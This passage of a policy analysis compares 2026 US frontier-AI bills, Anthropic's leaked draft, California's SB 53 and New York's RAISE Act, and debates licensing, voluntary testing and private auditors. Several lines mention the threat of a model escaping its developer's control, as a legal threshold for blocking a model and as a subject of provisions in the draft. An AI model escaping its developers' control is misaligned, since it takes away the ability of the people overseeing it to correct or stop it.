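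The bill's weak point is timing, because most of it would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those parts would start in September 2028, and at the recent pace developers would have released about 36 more frontier models by then. But the commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. For a year and a half, the secretary could stop a launch while developers had no finished standards to follow to avoid it. Developers had much the same complaint in June 2026.

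Jacobs called that power "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors also promised due process, which Anthropic did not get when it received 90 minutes' warning. Beyer said they were still asking experts for advice on the text, so the 18 months could change.

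The FRONTIER Act would barely affect launch dates. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) summarises the July version, which would require developers to publish a report on a model's abilities, restrictions and risks by the time they release it. They could write the report while they finish the model. The largest developers would also need to have their work checked by an independent verification organisation, a private company licensed by the Commerce Department.

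The fine for breaking these rules is small compared with what a developer could gain by launching early. If a model earned a hypothetical $10 million a day, a developer that launched it 14 days before its report was ready would gain $140 million and owe at most $14 million for each violation. It would have to commit at least ten violations at once for the fines to match the gain.

According to Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of the bill, an earlier version would have had verifiers watch for risks continuously and let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block any product that a verifier found too dangerous to release. A developer would therefore care most about what its verifier thought, and would have less reason to show CAISI a model early unless the verifier wanted CAISI's help.

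### Anthropic's draft and the backlash

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on October 16, 2026. The draft would let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

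The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

The ban on Fable 5 would almost certainly have failed this test. Commerce would have had to show that a technique was about to cause a billion dollars of damage, even though, by Anthropic's account, much weaker models could match it.

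The draft would also remove most of the reason to show a model to officials voluntarily. Suppose it cut the chance of a shutdown for an unreviewed model from 40% to 6%, while the chance for a reviewed model stayed at 5%. Submitting would then bring about $35 million in benefits. The conditions and disclosure in the example cost $40 million, so the developer wouldn't submit even if officials answered the same day.

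Anthropic's draft requires developers to let outside evaluators check their models for catastrophic risks. The evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department, but the draft sets no standards for them. The companies they examine could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

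Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it requires the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on sale. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, though a judge would reach that stage only after finding a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and so would already have considered the danger.

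Calvin's other complaint is harder to answer. The draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, which he thinks would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Leaving this to Congress is strange, given how fast Anthropic itself expects AI to improve.

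Hashim, who wrote the harshest of these reviews, credits the draft with good provisions on company security and ways to handle escaped models and automated AI research, areas where it improves on the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

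### California and New York

While Congress debates, states have passed laws that require disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on those that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

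New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's first version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's, but kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, describes both laws and a similar one in Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

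Neither law makes a developer wait for approval. In the decision rule, they add a small burden to every release, reviewed or not, so they hardly affect whether a company goes to the government first. They do discourage launching a model before publishing its report, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish the report by launch day.

There is little evidence on compliance. The main public test came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model's hacking ability as high, and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards the company hadn't put in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model with strong hacking ability could also work alone for long periods, but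 admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

That dispute shows how a disclosure law can affect what companies promise. SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's published framework, which makes precise promises legally riskier than vague ones, so any company's lawyers would now prefer "may" to "will". Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development less than two months after the law took effect, but it gave competition as the reason, and the timing alone doesn't show that the law played a part.

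Disclosure didn't satisfy advocates of stronger rules. On September 16, more than eight months after SB 53 took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to senators that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the models could do or whether companies kept their own safety commitments. The groups still wanted Congress to preserve state laws, because they feared Congress would replace them with something weaker.

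That fear has shaped the federal bills. The Great American AI Act, a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought that clause would make it do more harm than good. By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws.

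### What the companies have asked for

OpenAI has changed its request the most. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the company openly advocated licensing at the time. OpenAI then had the strongest model on the market, so a licensing requirement would have slowed the companies trying to catch up. Altman argued that government needed to step in because the risks would grow as models became more powerful, and he could have believed this even though licensing would also have benefited OpenAI.

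In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat a company as meeting the state's requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI. If California had agreed, developers would have had a new reason to show models to CAISI, because a safety agreement with it would have exempted them from the state's requirements. OpenAI already had such an agreement, so it would have qualified without signing anything new.

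Its June 2026 blueprint relies on private assessors, a checkpoint that depends on CAISI, and liability for severe harm with no blanket protection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a marked-up critique, finds the liability proposal the hardest to pin down, because the blueprint states only a principle and leaves lawmakers to write a workable standard. Requesting liability suggests that the company wants more than to protect itself, though endorsing a principle commits it to little until someone writes the details. The rest of the plan suits a company that launches often and has a close competitor, since private assessors could hire more staff when several models arrive at once.

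After losing Fable 5, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved before the government can block a model. The draft also leaked about a month before Anthropic went public, when investors would have greatly valued a promise that no official acting alone could switch off its models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic fears rules aimed at itself more than the government failing to restrain everyone.

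That may be too harsh. The draft's sections on escaped models and automated research would burden Anthropic, and the company backed SB 53 before California passed it, when most of its competitors did not. Anthropic more likely wants firm rules for developers and tight limits on officials, and had only one of these in mind when it wrote the part about blocking a model.

In March 2025, Google told the White House that it wanted one national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws, and warned against overly broad disclosure requirements. It also argued that responsibility should sit with whoever can prevent the harm, because a developer often can't see or control what its customers do with a model. These positions suit a company that sells AI through its cloud business and in consumer products in every state, but that doesn't make them wrong. A developer can't watch everything a bank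 does with its model, though it can test the model before the bank gets it.

Meta has resisted more than the others. It refused to sign the EU's code, and in August 2025 it announced a political fund to back California candidates who favour lighter AI rules, because, an executive said, the state's approach could stifle innovation. For years Meta gave away the weights of its main models. An approval rule would be especially awkward for a company that does this, because officials would know they couldn't stop a model's spread by refusing approval after its weights were released.

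Microsoft proposed in May 2023 that governments require licences for both the most capable models and the data centres that run them. It owns some of the world's largest data centres and could have met the requirements more easily than a newcomer.

### Should release need a licence?

The strongest reason for licensing is that Anthropic and OpenAI have both made some of their safety promises depend on what rivals do. A law that also binds the rivals removes that excuse for doing less. It can also provide written criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal, which would be better than a secret framework and phone calls from the White House.

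However, officials can't license a model as safe when nobody agrees how to tell whether it is. A vague standard would let them refuse a company they disliked, and a precise one would soon be out of date. Supporters reply that other regulators manage without a decisive test. The operator of a nuclear power station, for example, has to argue in writing that it's safe, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument. An AI developer could do the same, and the regulator would have to give written reasons for any refusal.

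This would work if the regulator had staff who could find the holes. A deadline would help developers but, as with drug reviews, might also lead to rushed decisions as it nears. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the regulator extend a review once, with a published reason, instead of relying on the informal requests that companies now find hard to refuse.

### Or should testing stay voluntary?

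Voluntary testing has produced most of what anyone outside the companies knows about unreleased models. Britain's AISI found the weaknesses in Fable 5 without any legal power, and developers have shared confidential details with testers partly because they trusted the testers to help. A company that has to submit its models might have its lawyers handle the process and share only what the law requires. Testers can also change a voluntary test in a week, while a regulator would need months to change a rule.

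Developers can leave a voluntary testing system if they have doubts about their models, and a government can disrupt the system with a single request, as the White House did to the British tests.

Congress could try to keep developers submitting models by rewarding them, for example with the narrow promise suggested earlier, which would rule out a ban over weaknesses that testers had already accepted. The reward would be small for a company that trusts officials. If the promise cut the chance of a shutdown after review from 5% to 1%, the developer in the example would accept only two more days of review. A company on bad terms with the administration would gain far more. If it put the chance at 30%, it would lose money by submitting in the 14-day example. A promise that cut the chance to 5% would add $120 million to the benefits and make submitting worthwhile. The promise would therefore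 help companies like Anthropic most, but only if they believed it.

### Can private auditors do the job?

In April 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. The FRONTIER Act builds on that idea. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that verifiers would compete on quality because each would have a track record, and that the Commerce Department could take away the licence of any that did biased or shoddy work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

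The obvious problem is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Foundation for American Innovation itself says that no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow or expensive, and a thorough test of a frontier model is both. Bullock predicted cheap, undemanding audits under Anthropic's draft, which has no licensing. But licensing would stop only the worst auditors, and it wouldn't make a developer rehire a good one that had embarrassed it.

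Assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and letting them know that some of their work will be rechecked takes away their reason to please the developer. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this arrangement on some pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The gain might be smaller for AI, because measuring smoke is much easier than measuring whether a model might escape its developer's control, but the arrangement is cheap to copy.

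The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to write rules on conflicts of interest, so the department could adopt something like this. It would first need an office to write them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that a single line in the bill's list of definitions creates the position of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who has to write all the rules and license the verifiers.

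### Are there enough testers?

All of these designs need people who can find dangerous abilities in a model that its own developers may not fully understand, and few people can do this. CAISI's budget is about $10 million a year, or roughly $420,000 per frontier launch at the 2026 pace if it spent money on nothing else. If it put teams inside five companies, as the SAFE AI Act would require, each team would have about $2 million a year, and the companies it was examining could outbid it for staff.

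More money helps but doesn't solve the problem. The much larger British institute still hadn't finished testing Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra when they came out.

Supporters of private verifiers think the government is the wrong place to build this expertise. The *Washington Examiner* piece argues that Congress shouldn't simply fund CAISI to run the tests, because "the tests don't exist yet" and it would be better to have several companies inventing them. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that OpenAI's plan would have to create an industry of assessors from scratch. Because there are only about five frontier labs, it thinks the government might do the job faster and more independently.

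The small number of labs supports the institute's view for now. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another LessWrong post, counts only about five companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Five customers can't support many competing auditors, and an auditor that lost one of them would lose perhaps a third or a half of its income. Competition among auditors makes more sense if the rules later spread to dozens of developers. Until then, a single well-paid public team could follow the same few companies from one model to the next without needing to win their business.

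All signatories to the September accord are supposed to hire a private auditor by December 31, which will give an early indication of how many private auditors there are.
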